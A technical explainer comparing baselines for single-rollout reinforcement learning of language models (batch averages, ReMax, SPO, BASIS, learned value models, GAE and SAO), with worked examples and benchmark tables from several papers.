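When the policy writes eight emails to the same landlord, their average reward is a reasonable estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on that task. With only one email, the estimate has to come from something else. The options differ in accuracy and in how much compute they need, and the choice matters more when a learned model produces the scores.

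### Groups with nothing to compare

Group averages have a weakness too, since the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts has equal rewards with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at $p=0.5$ but 43% at $p=0.1$ or $p=0.9$. When Xu and Ding trained a model on mathematics with GRPO, the share of rollouts in groups with equal rewards rose from about 60% to over 80%.

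One remedy, dynamic sampling, keeps generating rollouts until the group has at least one success and one failure. This takes $1/(p(1-p))-1$ rollouts on average, which is 3 at $p=0.5$, about 10 at $p=0.1$ and about 100 at $p=0.01$. A single-rollout method with an accurate baseline doesn't need these extra rollouts. At $p=0.1$ it gives a success an advantage of 0.9 and a failure an advantage of −0.1, so every rollout has some effect on the policy. A zero advantage is appropriate when the policy already solves a task every time, because there is little left to learn from it. An accurate baseline also gives an advantage close to zero in that case.

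A scalar reward model almost never gives two rollouts exactly the same score, so the problem of tied scores largely disappears. But GRPO gives a meaningless difference as much weight as a large one, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group of two emails scores 0.600 and 0.601, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0.1 and 0.9. The advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ rollouts, because the gaps between the scores shrink along with the standard deviation, although *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that it explodes as the standard deviation approaches zero.

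### No baseline, or the batch average

The simplest option is to use no baseline and take the reward itself as the advantage, $A_i=r_i$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the policy then learns only from its successes. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics this way, with one rollout per task. After 300 steps, the model averaged 19.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for GRPO with groups of eight. On five tests of other skills, such as coding and general knowledge, it scored 60.9%, down from 68.2% before training. The damage depends on the rest of the algorithm. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token, training without a baseline reached 45.8% on the mathematics benchmarks.

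The next option is to subtract the average over the batch. REINFORCE++ samples one rollout for each of $B$ tasks and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_B)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_B)},$$

after deducting the KL penalty from the rewards. Each reward is part of the average it is compared with, but in a batch of 1,024 its influence is negligible. This baseline costs nothing beyond the rollouts themselves.

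The weakness of a batch average is that every task gets the same baseline. If the average is 0.5, a success on a task that the policy solves 90% of the time gets an advantage of 0.5, although it exceeds the policy's average reward on that task by only 0.1. This error can be at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it has no fixed limit with a reward model trained on preferences, because the model's scores are unbounded.

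### The offset between tasks

Because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of each task's scores arbitrary, a reward model's scores can contain a constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the task. The following example shows what that can do to a batch of two tasks, where the batch average is 1.0:

| | Usual score | Score of this rollout | Advantage with the batch average | Advantage with the task's usual score |
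|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Task 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Comparing each rollout with the batch average gives both updates the wrong sign. Training makes the task 1 rollout more likely even though it was worse than usual for that task, and makes the task 2 rollout less likely even though it was better than usual.

Even so, this error is noise and not bias. We can split the advantage into two parts:

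$$r(x,y)-b=\big(r(x,y)-V(x)\big)+\big(V(x)-b\big),$$

where $V(x)$ is the task's value and $b$ is the batch average. The first part is the correct advantage. The second is 2.0 for every rollout of task 1, good or bad, so like any constant baseline it leaves the expected update unchanged. If the policy attempted task 1 many times, the good rollouts would get a stronger push than the bad ones, and only that difference would remain.

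An inaccurate baseline can make the update much noisier. For the policy that writes emails A, B and C, the variance of the update is about 0.03 if the baseline is the task's value, but about 2.8 if the baseline is 2 points too low, as it is for task 1. The average update is the same, but estimating it equally well with the low baseline takes nearly 100 times as many rollouts.

Few training runs attempt the same task that often before the policy changes, so much of this noise never cancels. A baseline that is always too low for a task also encourages the policy to repeat whatever it tried first, as Chung and colleagues found in their simulations. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation then shrinks the useful part of the advantage, because the offsets make that standard deviation larger. If offsets vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 2, while scores within a task vary by 0.28,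 as they do for the three emails, the useful part of a typical advantage is only about 0.14 after the division.

How large the offsets are in practice is less clear. The loss leaves them free, but one network produces all the scores, so they may not differ wildly between similar tasks. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence, because they tested REINFORCE++ with a learned scorer. They trained a Llama-3-8B model on 20,000 varied tasks, using a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preference pairs, and then measured its performance on a chat benchmark:

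| Method | Rollouts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, batch average | 1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, group average | 4 | 46.8 |
| RLOO, average of the other rollouts in the group | 4 | 44.6 |
| ReMax, one greedy rollout | 2 | 45.1 |

All the methods except REINFORCE++ cancel the offsets completely, yet none clearly outperformed it. The comparison used only one reward model and one benchmark, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the offsets. Still, the result is evidence that a batch average can be useful with a learned scorer.

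### One greedy rollout

ReMax, which Li and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, proposed for RLHF, removes the offset with a second rollout of the same task. The policy writes one email by sampling as usual, and another, $\hat y$, by choosing the most probable token at every step. The advantage is the difference between their scores:

$$A=r(x,y)-r(x,\hat y).$$

Both scores contain the same constant $c(x)$, so it cancels. The expected update stays correct because the greedy email depends only on the task and the policy, not on which email the policy sampled.

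However, the greedy score can be a poor estimate of the task's value. If we treat each of the three emails as a single choice, the greedy one is A, which is the most probable but has the lowest score. The baseline is 0.2 instead of the true value of 0.46, and the advantages are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, so sampling an email never makes it less likely. The variance of the update is about 0.11, which is half the variance without a baseline but almost four times the variance with the true value as the baseline.

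ReMax also doubles the number of rollouts and scores, although only the sampled rollout trains the policy. A group of two would need the same number and train the policy on both rollouts. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that ReMax relies on three properties of RLHF: rollouts are fast to generate, the chosen token determines the next state, and one reward covers the whole rollout. The first two often don't hold for agents. A greedy rollout with 40 tool calls is slow, and a search engine may return different results when a query is repeated.

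### A running record for each task

Xu and Ding's Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) compares a rollout with the policy's earlier attempts at the same task. It assumes each reward is either 0 or 1.

1. Before training, the policy attempts each task eight times. If it succeeds twice, SPO stores a success count $\alpha=2$ and a failure count $\beta=6$. These are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its mean, $\hat v=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)=0.25$, is the estimated value.
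2. During training, the policy attempts the task once. If it succeeds, the advantage is $1-0.25=0.75$.
3. SPO then updates the counts with $\alpha\leftarrow\rho\alpha+r$ and $\beta\leftarrow\rho\beta+(1-r)$. With $\rho=0.9$, they become 2.8 and 5.4, and the estimate rises to 0.34.
4. SPO subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation.
5. It picks tasks for the next batch with weights proportional to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$. A task that the policy solves half the time is 11 times as likely to come up as one that it always solves.

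The factor $\rho$ controls how quickly old results lose weight. Xu and Ding make earlier results count less when the policy has changed more by setting $\rho$ to $2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last attempted the task, and $D_{\text{half}}$ is the divergence at which an old result loses half its weight. They keep $\rho$ between 0.875 and 0.96, which corresponds to a memory of about 8 to 25 attempts.

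The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because using the old estimate keeps the baseline independent of the new rollout. If SPO updated the record first, the rollout's own success would raise the baseline to 0.34 and reduce the advantage to 0.66.

Step 4 also reduces an error that comes with using any stored record. When the policy improves on most tasks, the records lag behind and most advantages are too high. Subtracting the batch average removes the part of this error that all tasks share.

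Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with access to Python, using 2,048 tasks per batch for SPO and 256 tasks with eight rollouts each for GRPO. Their headline gain of 3.4 points is for majority votes over 32 answers, where SPO scored 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. The average accuracy of a single answer was almost the same, at 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on two of the five benchmarks.

Further smaller-scale tests on one benchmark support the design. Training on normalised rewards alone, without the stored values, did much worse. Without the eight initial attempts per task, training was unstable at first and never fully caught up.

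SPO's reported 4.35-fold gain in speed comes from a simulation, not a training run. There, SPO starts 48 rollouts and uses the first 24 to finish, which takes 112 seconds. GRPO starts six groups of eight and uses the first three groups to finish, which takes 486 seconds. The gain would hold in training only if rollout times vary as much as the simulation assumes and dropping the slowest rollouts does no harm. Slow rollouts may come from the hardest tasks, in which case the policy would be trained less on those tasks.

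### Rollouts of different lengths and ages

SPO has a flaw that matters for long rollouts. It adjusts the advantages to average zero over *rollouts* but averages its loss over *tokens*, so long rollouts count for more. Suppose a 100-token success has an advantage of +1 and a 900-token failure has −1. The average over the two rollouts is zero, but over the 1,000 tokens it is −0.8, and most of the update makes the long rollout less likely.

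*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by weighting each advantage by its number of tokens when computing the mean and standard deviation. In the example, the weighted mean is −0.8, and subtracting it gives advantages of 1.8 and −0.2. Multiplied by 100 and 900 tokens, these become 180 and −180, which sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales both advantages by the same factor.

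SPO++ also corrects for rollouts that finish at different times. SPO updates its records in the order results arrive, so a slow rollout from an old version of the policy can count as the newest evidence. SPO++ instead weights each result by the age of the version that generated it, multiplying the weight by 0.875 for each newer version, which leaves about half after five. It sets each rollout's baseline when the rollout starts and keeps it unchanged.

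Ruan and colleagues compared both methods on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on mathematics with Python. They measured the average reward over the whole training run:

| Task and model | SPO | SPO++ | Difference in reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.53 | 0.72 | +7.9 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.52 | 0.68 | +4.9 points |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.22 | 0.24 | +5.0 points |

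On ALFWorld the gap had narrowed by the end, so faster learning accounted for much of the benefit. In a separate test of ten training steps, the token weighting alone added 10.7 points. The remaining changes together added 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 9.7 over three runs, so there is no clear evidence that dating the results helps. All the models were small. Still, the token weighting is a simple fix, and it doesn't depend on whether a program or a reward model produces the score.

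### Borrowing from other tasks

SPO learns about a task only when the policy attempts it again. With 17,398 tasks and 512 rollouts per step, as in Gong and colleagues' experiments, that takes about 34 steps on average. BASIS keeps its estimates current by using the rewards of all the other tasks in the batch. Its baseline for task $i$ is a weighted average:

$$b_i=\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{V_iV_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{k\neq i}V_k^2/\sigma_k^2},$$

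where $V_j$ is the value of task $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of its reward. Gong and colleagues prove that, if the values and variances were known, these weights would give the smallest squared error of any unbiased weighted average. In practice, BASIS inserts estimates $\hat V_j$ and, for rewards of 0 and 1, sets the variance to $\hat V_j(1-\hat V_j)$.

The formula is easier to understand in a different form:

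$$b_i=\hat V_i\times\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\hat V_j r_j/\hat\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}\hat V_j^2/\hat\sigma_j^2}.$$

The baseline is the task's own estimate multiplied by a correction factor, which is above 1 if the other tasks are doing better than expected. Suppose the task's estimate is 0.4 and there are only two other tasks, with estimates of 0.5 and 0.8, which both succeed. The factor is 1.4, so the baseline is 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. In a real batch, the factor depends on hundreds of rewards, so luck on a few tasks hardly changes it.

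The estimates come from rollouts that the initial policy generates before training, 64 for each task in the main experiment. If $\hat p$ is the share that succeeded, BASIS computes

$$\hat V_\beta=\frac{\hat p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-\hat p+\hat p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

This estimate is the success rate of the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point and improve more, so lowering $\beta$ imitates the progress of training. For a task with $\hat p=0.2$, the estimate is 0.23 at $\beta=5$, 0.40 at $\beta=1$ and 0.75 at $\beta=0.4$. At every step, BASIS tries 230 values of $\beta$ and keeps the one whose baselines best predict the rewards in the current batch. In the experiments, $\beta$ started near 5 and settled around 0.4 by step 80.

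Because each rollout's reward helps to choose $\beta$, the baseline is not fully independent of the rollout. Gong and colleagues suggest choosing $\beta$ from the previous batch when this matters. A single $\beta$ also has to describe progress on every task. If the initial policy failed or succeeded in all 64 attempts at a task, the formula gives 0 or 1 throughout training, so BASIS uses a baseline of zero for those tasks.

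To measure accuracy, Gong and colleagues estimated each task's true value from 256 rollouts of a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. BASIS had 69% lower squared error than the batch average, and also lower squared error than a group average over eight rollouts. The batch average's error nearly doubled when the standard deviation of task values within a batch rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Offsets from a reward model would increase that spread.

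They then trained Qwen3-4B with 512 rollouts per step, divided either into 64 tasks with eight rollouts each or into 512 tasks with one. BASIS ran for 150 steps and the other methods for 300. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for three versions of the policy objective, including GPG, which drops PPO's probability ratio:

| Objective | 64 tasks × 8 rollouts | 512 × 1, no baseline | 512 × 1, batch average | 512 × 1, BASIS |
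|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 19.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| GPG | 49.2% | 22.7% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
| GSPO | 50.2% | 45.8% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

BASIS came within about two points of the groups of eight in roughly half the training time, for example 8.3 hours instead of 15.5 with the GRPO objective. With GSPO, the plain batch average did better than BASIS, even though BASIS is the more accurate baseline, but the batch average had twice as many training steps.

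These times exclude the rollouts generated before training. BASIS generates 64 for each of 17,398 tasks, or about 1.1 million, which is more than 14 times the 76,800 it uses during training. Gong and colleagues report that this took a few hours on the same four GPUs, and that the overhead per experiment is below 5% because many experiments share these rollouts. A developer who trains only once would lose a good part of the seven hours saved. Using fewer initial rollouts is possible but less accurate, since going from 8 to 64 per task cut the error by more than half.

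### Values from the policy itself, and from repeated states

Two other methods also use one rollout per task, but they estimate values at points within the rollout as well as at the start. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network both to choose better actions and to predict rewards. It reserves two entries in the policy's vocabulary that the policy can never output. The predicted value just before each action is the difference between the scores the network gives these two entries.

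SAPO therefore has a learned value but no separate value model. On ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, it matched the success rate of PPO with a separate value model, while using 24.8% less peak GPU memory and 23.1% less time per iteration. Learning to predict rewards in the same network can disturb the policy. Liang and colleagues found that training worked better when they scaled the prediction targets down, so that predicting them didn't require large differences between the two entries.

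*Tracking the Moving Frontier* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Long-Short Term Advantage Estimator, which counts past results instead of learning to predict them. It keeps a record for each task, much like SPO's, but starts from half a success and half a failure, so it needs no rollouts before training. It also stores recent rollouts of the task and looks in them for situations identical to those in the current rollout, such as the same page of the online shop. The average later reward from each matching situation gives a separate signal for each step. The stored rollouts are used only for comparison, and the policy is trained only on the current one.

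Yao and colleagues report that their method matches or beats group methods on household, shopping and mathematics tasks with fewer rollouts. Counting works when situations repeat exactly, as they do in a simulated shop. Two half-written emails are almost never identical, so there would be few repeats from which to compute a separate signal for each step. SAPO can estimate the value of an email or task it has never seen, because a network can generalise from similar ones.

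### What changes when the scores are graded and noisy

The tests of SPO, SPO++, SAPO and the Long-Short Term estimator all used checkable rewards, as did the main tests of BASIS. The chat experiment for REINFORCE++ used a reward model, as did one small experiment by Gong and colleagues. For most of these methods, then, we can only infer what would happen with a learned scorer.

Success and failure counts make no sense for a score of 0.58, but the moving average that Xu and Ding suggest, $\hat v\leftarrow\hat v+\eta\,(r-\hat v)$, works for any number. The task weights are harder to adapt because $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}$ is the standard deviation only when the reward is either 0 or 1. For graded scores, SPO would have to track each task's variance separately.

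Even a rough record for each task should remove most of the offset. If scores within a task have a standard deviation of 0.28, the average of eight has a standard error of about 0.1, small compared with an offset of 2. Collecting eight initial scores per task could therefore be worthwhile with a scalar reward model. With a reward agent that runs code or searches the web for several minutes before scoring, it could take more resources than the training itself.

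A per-task baseline corrects only errors that affect all rollouts of a task equally. If the reward model scores every poem 5 points too high, the baseline for a poem task also rises by 5, so the advantage is still correct. But if it scores emails higher for being long, longer emails still get a higher advantage than they should. Random errors in the current rollout's score also carry over into its advantage, whatever the baseline.

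Part of SPO's argument against groups would also be weaker with a scalar reward model, which rarely gives equal scores within a group. Equal scores are more common with a generative judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, but less common than with binary rewards.

Arbitrary zero points are a particular problem for BASIS because it multiplies each task's estimate by a correction factor. If the factor is 1.1, a task with an estimate of 3.0 gets a baseline of 3.3, and a task with an estimate of −1.0 gets −1.1. Better results elsewhere would therefore raise the first baseline and lower the second, even though the two tasks may differ only by an offset. Success rates don't have this problem because they have a natural zero.

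Gong and colleagues' experiment suggests that BASIS can work despite the difficulty. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 5,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, then used it to train a policy on 2,048 tasks. Both models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. BASIS estimated values and variances from 32 initial responses per task. Later in training, the policy earned higher rewards with BASIS than with no baseline or with the batch average as the baseline. But these rewards came from the same reward model that trained the policy, so the experiment shows that BASIS raises the score faster, not whether it produces better responses.

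| Baseline | Cost beyond one rollout per task | Effect on a per-task offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Leaves it in |
| Batch average (REINFORCE++) | None | Removes only the average over tasks |
| Greedy rollout (ReMax) | A second rollout and score each time | Cancels it exactly |
| Running record (SPO) | 8 initial rollouts per task | Removes most of it |
| Weighted average (BASIS) | 32 or 64 initial rollouts per task | Removes most of it, but rescales the rest |
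| Policy's own prediction (SAPO) | Additional training of the shared network | Removes what the network learns to predict |

SPO and the Long-Short Term estimator also need the same tasks to come up repeatedly. Tasks usually repeat when training uses a fixed set of mathematics problems, but a training run may use each request from a real user only once. For such requests, the point of comparison can come from a batch average that ignores the task, additional rollouts for every new request, or a network that can predict the value of tasks it wasn't trained on.

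## Is a learned value model worth its cost?

A value model, or critic, is a network that reads the task and the rollout so far and predicts the reward the current policy will end up with. This prediction can serve as a baseline even for a request that comes up only once. PPO normally uses a value model. Many developers dropped the value model when GRPO appeared, but in 2026 some brought it back for long tasks that use tools.

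Value models and reward models are easy to confuse because both are usually language models with a last layer that outputs a number. The reward model scores the finished email, while the value model predicts that score before the email is written. If the reward model gives the tenant's email 0.6 and the value model predicted 0.46, the advantage is 0.14. The reward model usually stays fixed during training, but the value model has to keep changing because the policy's scores rise as it improves. Since the value model is trained on the reward model's scores, an accurate one will predict inflated scores for long emails if the reward model overrates them.

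### Dividing one reward between two actions

A value model can also predict the reward partway through a rollout. Suppose the policy first searches for the landlord's legal duties and then writes the email. The value model predicts 0.5 before the search and 0.8 after it, because the results contain the relevant rule. The policy then writes a rude email that ignores the rule, and the reward model scores it 0.4.

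The *temporal-difference (TD) error* of an action measures how much the outlook changed because of it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

$s_t$ is everything in the rollout before action $t$, $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $r_t$ is the reward that arrives right after the action. This reward is zero until the end unless the scorer also rewards individual steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in this example. Nothing remains to predict after the last action, so $V$ is then zero. The search has a TD error of 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the email has a TD error of 0.4 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.4. They add up to −0.1, which is the reward of 0.4 minus the first prediction of 0.5.

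*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) turns these errors into advantages, working backwards from the end:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of what happens later counts towards an earlier action.

| $\lambda$ | Advantage of the search | Advantage of the email |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
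| 1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

At $\lambda=1$ the policy becomes less likely to run a useful search, because a bad email followed it. At $\lambda=0$ the search gets full credit, but only because the value model considered it useful. With $V_0$ and $V_1$ for the two predictions and $R$ for the reward, the advantage of the search is

$$\hat A_{\text{search}}=(1-\lambda)V_1+\lambda R-V_0,$$

a blend of the prediction after the search and the reward that the email actually earned.

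Suppose the search was useless and the correct second prediction was 0.5. The error of 0.3 then raises the advantage of the search by 0.3 at $\lambda=0$, by 0.15 at $\lambda=0.5$ and not at all at $\lambda=1$. However, a higher $\lambda$ adds more noise to the advantage. If the scores of the emails that might follow the search have a standard deviation of 0.28, the noise they add has a standard deviation of 0.28 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.14 at $\lambda=0.5$. A low $\lambda$ therefore needs an accurate value model, while a high $\lambda$ needs more rollouts to average out the noise.

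In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that an error in a later prediction biases the average update only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and the error depends on what the policy did earlier. If the value model's prediction is 0.3 too high after every possible search, the error acts like a constant baseline and adds only noise. The derivation assumes that the value model has not learned from the same rollouts.

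In practice each token counts as an action, so a rollout may have tens of thousands of actions. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, only 0.6% of the final TD error reaches a token 100 places earlier. VAPO, a 2025 PPO variant for long reasoning, therefore adjusts $\lambda$ to the rollout's length $l$. Hou and colleagues use $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$, which is 0.993 for 100 tokens and 0.99993 for 10,000. In both cases slightly more than half of the final error reaches the first token. They train the value model itself with $\lambda=1$, so its target at every point is the rollout's final reward. In the example, both predictions would move towards 0.4.

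### Memory, cold starts and instability

The value model is typically as large as the policy, and training it requires memory for its own gradients and optimiser state. Hou and colleagues estimate that the value model roughly doubles training memory. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also lists the resources the value model requires as a drawback of PPO.

A new value model also starts out with poor predictions. Developers often copy the policy's weights and replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number, which at first has little to do with rewards. One measure of its accuracy is the *explained variance*,

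$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the reward that the rollout went on to earn. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the same number every time. Bai and colleagues trained a value model for ten steps before letting it affect the policy, and its explained variance was still about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python interpreter. A value of −5 means that the errors vary six times as much as the rewards themselves. The two models took about 30 and 36 steps to reach zero.

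Poor predictions can also lead to worse ones. They make the advantages noisy, which damages the policy, and the damaged policy then receives rewards that the value model has not learned to predict.

Some methods keep a learned value but avoid a second full network. Liang and colleagues propose SAPO, in which the policy and the value share a network. They also describe Hydra-PPO, which adds two small sets of trainable weights to one frozen model, one for the policy and one for the value. A variant called J-Hydra uses a single small set for both, at the risk that the two objectives interfere. VinePPO has no value network and instead estimates the value at a point in the rollout by generating several continuations from there, which uses less memory but requires more rollouts.

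### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In *synchronous* training, the policy completes a whole batch of rollouts before the optimiser updates it, so hardware that finishes early sits idle until the longest rollout ends. *Asynchronous* training runs generation and optimisation at the same time, on separate processors. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that Z.ai built for its open model GLM-5.

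A group method brings back some of the waiting, because a group is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes. Suppose each rollout has a 90% chance of taking 3 minutes and a 10% chance of taking 40. A group of eight then has a 57% chance of taking 40 minutes. The processors can work on other tasks in the meantime, but the policy keeps changing. If the trainer updates it every five minutes, the rollouts that finished early are about seven versions out of date when the group is complete.

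A single rollout can enter training as soon as it ends, but it may contain text from several versions of the policy. In Bai and colleagues' system, each new version continues unfinished rollouts from where the previous version stopped. The beginning of a long rollout can therefore come from a much older version than the end.

### SAO, step by step

Hou and colleagues published Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO) in July 2026. It generates one rollout per task and trains on whichever rollouts finish first, in batches of 128. The rest of the method deals with outdated tokens and inaccurate values.

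PPO's ratio divides each token's current probability by its probability under the old policy. When several versions of the policy have contributed to one rollout, recomputing the old probabilities would require keeping all those versions. SAO instead stores each token's probability when the token is generated. On mathematics, it ignores every token whose ratio is outside the range from 0.7 to 6, whatever the sign of the token's advantage. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, its ratio is 0.5, so SAO ignores it. PPO would still use that token if its advantage were positive.

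This masking corrects only part of the problem. Bai and colleagues show that the ratio for a single token accounts for how likely the current policy is to write that token, but not for how likely the policy is to reach the situation in which the token was written. For example, an older policy may have run searches that the current one would never try.

SAO changes the training of the value model in several ways:

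- **More frequent updates.** The value model gets two updates for each update of the policy, so that its predictions keep up.
- **Frozen attention.** Hou and colleagues found that the value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and traced this mainly to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. SAO freezes these layers and trains the expert layers, which process each token separately.
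- **Pretraining.** The value model learns to predict rewards from a large set of rollouts before reinforcement learning begins. Hou and colleagues call this essential, but they publish neither the size of the dataset nor a result without it.
- **Skipping the environment's text.** After a tool call, SAO compares the value at the last token of the call with the value at the first token of the policy's next action. It computes no TD errors inside the search results, because the policy didn't write them.

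The value model still receives the search results before making its next prediction, which is how the prediction in the email example could rise to 0.8. *ClawGym II* (2026), another study of tool-using models, also leaves the environment's tokens out of the policy and value losses.

### What SAO gained

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics with Python and on software tasks. They compared SAO with GRPO on the same number of rollouts. For mathematics, each batch held 128 tasks with one rollout each for SAO, and 16 tasks with eight each for GRPO. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so the fair comparison is a version of GRPO with SAO's masking:

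| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software issues | 23.0% | 27.0% | 29.8% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 80.4% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME, harder mathematics | 53.3% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025, competition mathematics | 75.2% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench, olympiad mathematics | 53.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

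SAO scores higher on every benchmark, but the gaps are modest. Its 2.8-point lead on SWE-Bench Verified amounts to 14 of the 500 issues, and its 3.8-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to about one of the 30 problems. The mathematics scores average several evaluation runs, but Hou and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The two methods also performed about equally until step 400.

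With the masking as its only addition, SAO scored 94.2% on AIME 2025, just 0.7 points above GRPO with masking. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the improved value model and not from single rollouts as such. Removing or replacing parts of SAO had these effects:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One value update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
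| All layers of the value model trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO, without masking | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of the task's last eight rewards as the baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |

VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps even though it has a value model, so masking matters for stability with either kind of baseline. In a separate comparison after 400 steps, Hou and colleagues gave all tokens of a turn the same advantage, which reached at most 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% when each token had its own advantage.

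The running average did surprisingly poorly, ending slightly below the model's starting score on AIME 2025 and only two points above it on BeyondAIME. Hou and colleagues conclude that a well-trained value model is necessary, but SPO and BASIS, which don't have one, both roughly matched group methods. They did not test SPO, which may have done better than the running average because it makes initial attempts at each task. Their experiment is good evidence against using a running average on its own, but not against every baseline that uses stored rewards.

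### A test with a learned scorer

Those experiments used tasks with checkable answers. In another test, the language model GLM-4.7 judged a writing task, giving a reward of 1 if a text was good and in the preferred style, and 0 otherwise. During training, the preferred style changed from cute to *chuunibyou*, a Japanese term for grandiose teenage fantasy, and then to classical. The prompt asked the policy to pick one of three styles. In the final phase, classical replaced academic on that list, so the policy had to learn only the first change from rewards alone.

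After each change, SAO's rewards recovered faster and settled at a higher level than those of a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline. The stored average lagged behind, as it would with a judge that changes during training, like DeepSeek-V4's. But the rewards were 0 or 1, and the policy only had to choose among three styles, so the test is only weak evidence about graded scores or subtler preferences.

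Hou and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to smaller models, RLHF without tools, or tasks with shorter rollouts.

### Use in the GLM models

Z.ai adopted SAO for GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about the model, reports that the team switched to PPO with a critic that judges each attempt individually, and that the reward for coding tasks was usually a pass-or-fail check. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the method again for the next model, along with a technique that splits the record of a long attempt into condensed segments. Splitting makes group comparisons awkward because two attempts at the same task can produce different numbers of segments with different starting points. A value model can make a separate prediction at the start of each segment.

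Z.ai's continued use of SAO suggests that the method works for very large models, but none of these accounts isolates its contribution. Z.ai is also not an independent judge, since Hou and his co-author Li worked on SAO as interns there.

### Training without a pretrained value model

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained value model or the procedure for building it. Bai and colleagues therefore built a version without pretraining, called LiSAO, and compared it with GRPO on Qwen3-4B. The policy solved mathematics problems either in a single reply or over several turns with Python, and a program checked the answers. They also developed Li2SAO, which begins with groups and later switches to single rollouts. The table gives average accuracy on three years of AIME problems:

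| Task and method | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% |
| Single reply, LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% |
| Single reply, Li2SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% |
| With Python, GRPO | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| With Python, LiSAO | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| With Python, Li2SAO | 52.2% | 64.6% |

In training on single replies, GRPO led LiSAO for most of the run, by 11.1 points at step 200. With Python as a tool, LiSAO started behind and finished slightly ahead. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the rollouts. A tool-using rollout may combine a good plan, a useful call and a later mistake, which a value model can distinguish. A single reply has less to separate, so a group average is already a good baseline.

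The paper attributes LiSAO's slow start to the untrained value model. That fits the runs with Python, where LiSAO was behind from the beginning. But on single replies it fell behind only after about step 50, when the value model's explained variance was already positive, so the untrained value model can't fully explain the lag.

Li2SAO uses groups of eight rollouts while the value model learns. The policy trains on ordinary group advantages, and the value model learns to predict each rollout's reward minus the group's average. Subtracting the average keeps the value model from scoring well just by recognising easy tasks. An additional loss penalises it unless it values a successful rollout clearly above a failed one. Training switches to single rollouts after ten steps in a row in which the value model's explained variance exceeds 0.2 and it ranks more than 65% of success-failure pairs correctly.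 In these runs the switch came at steps 142 and 137.

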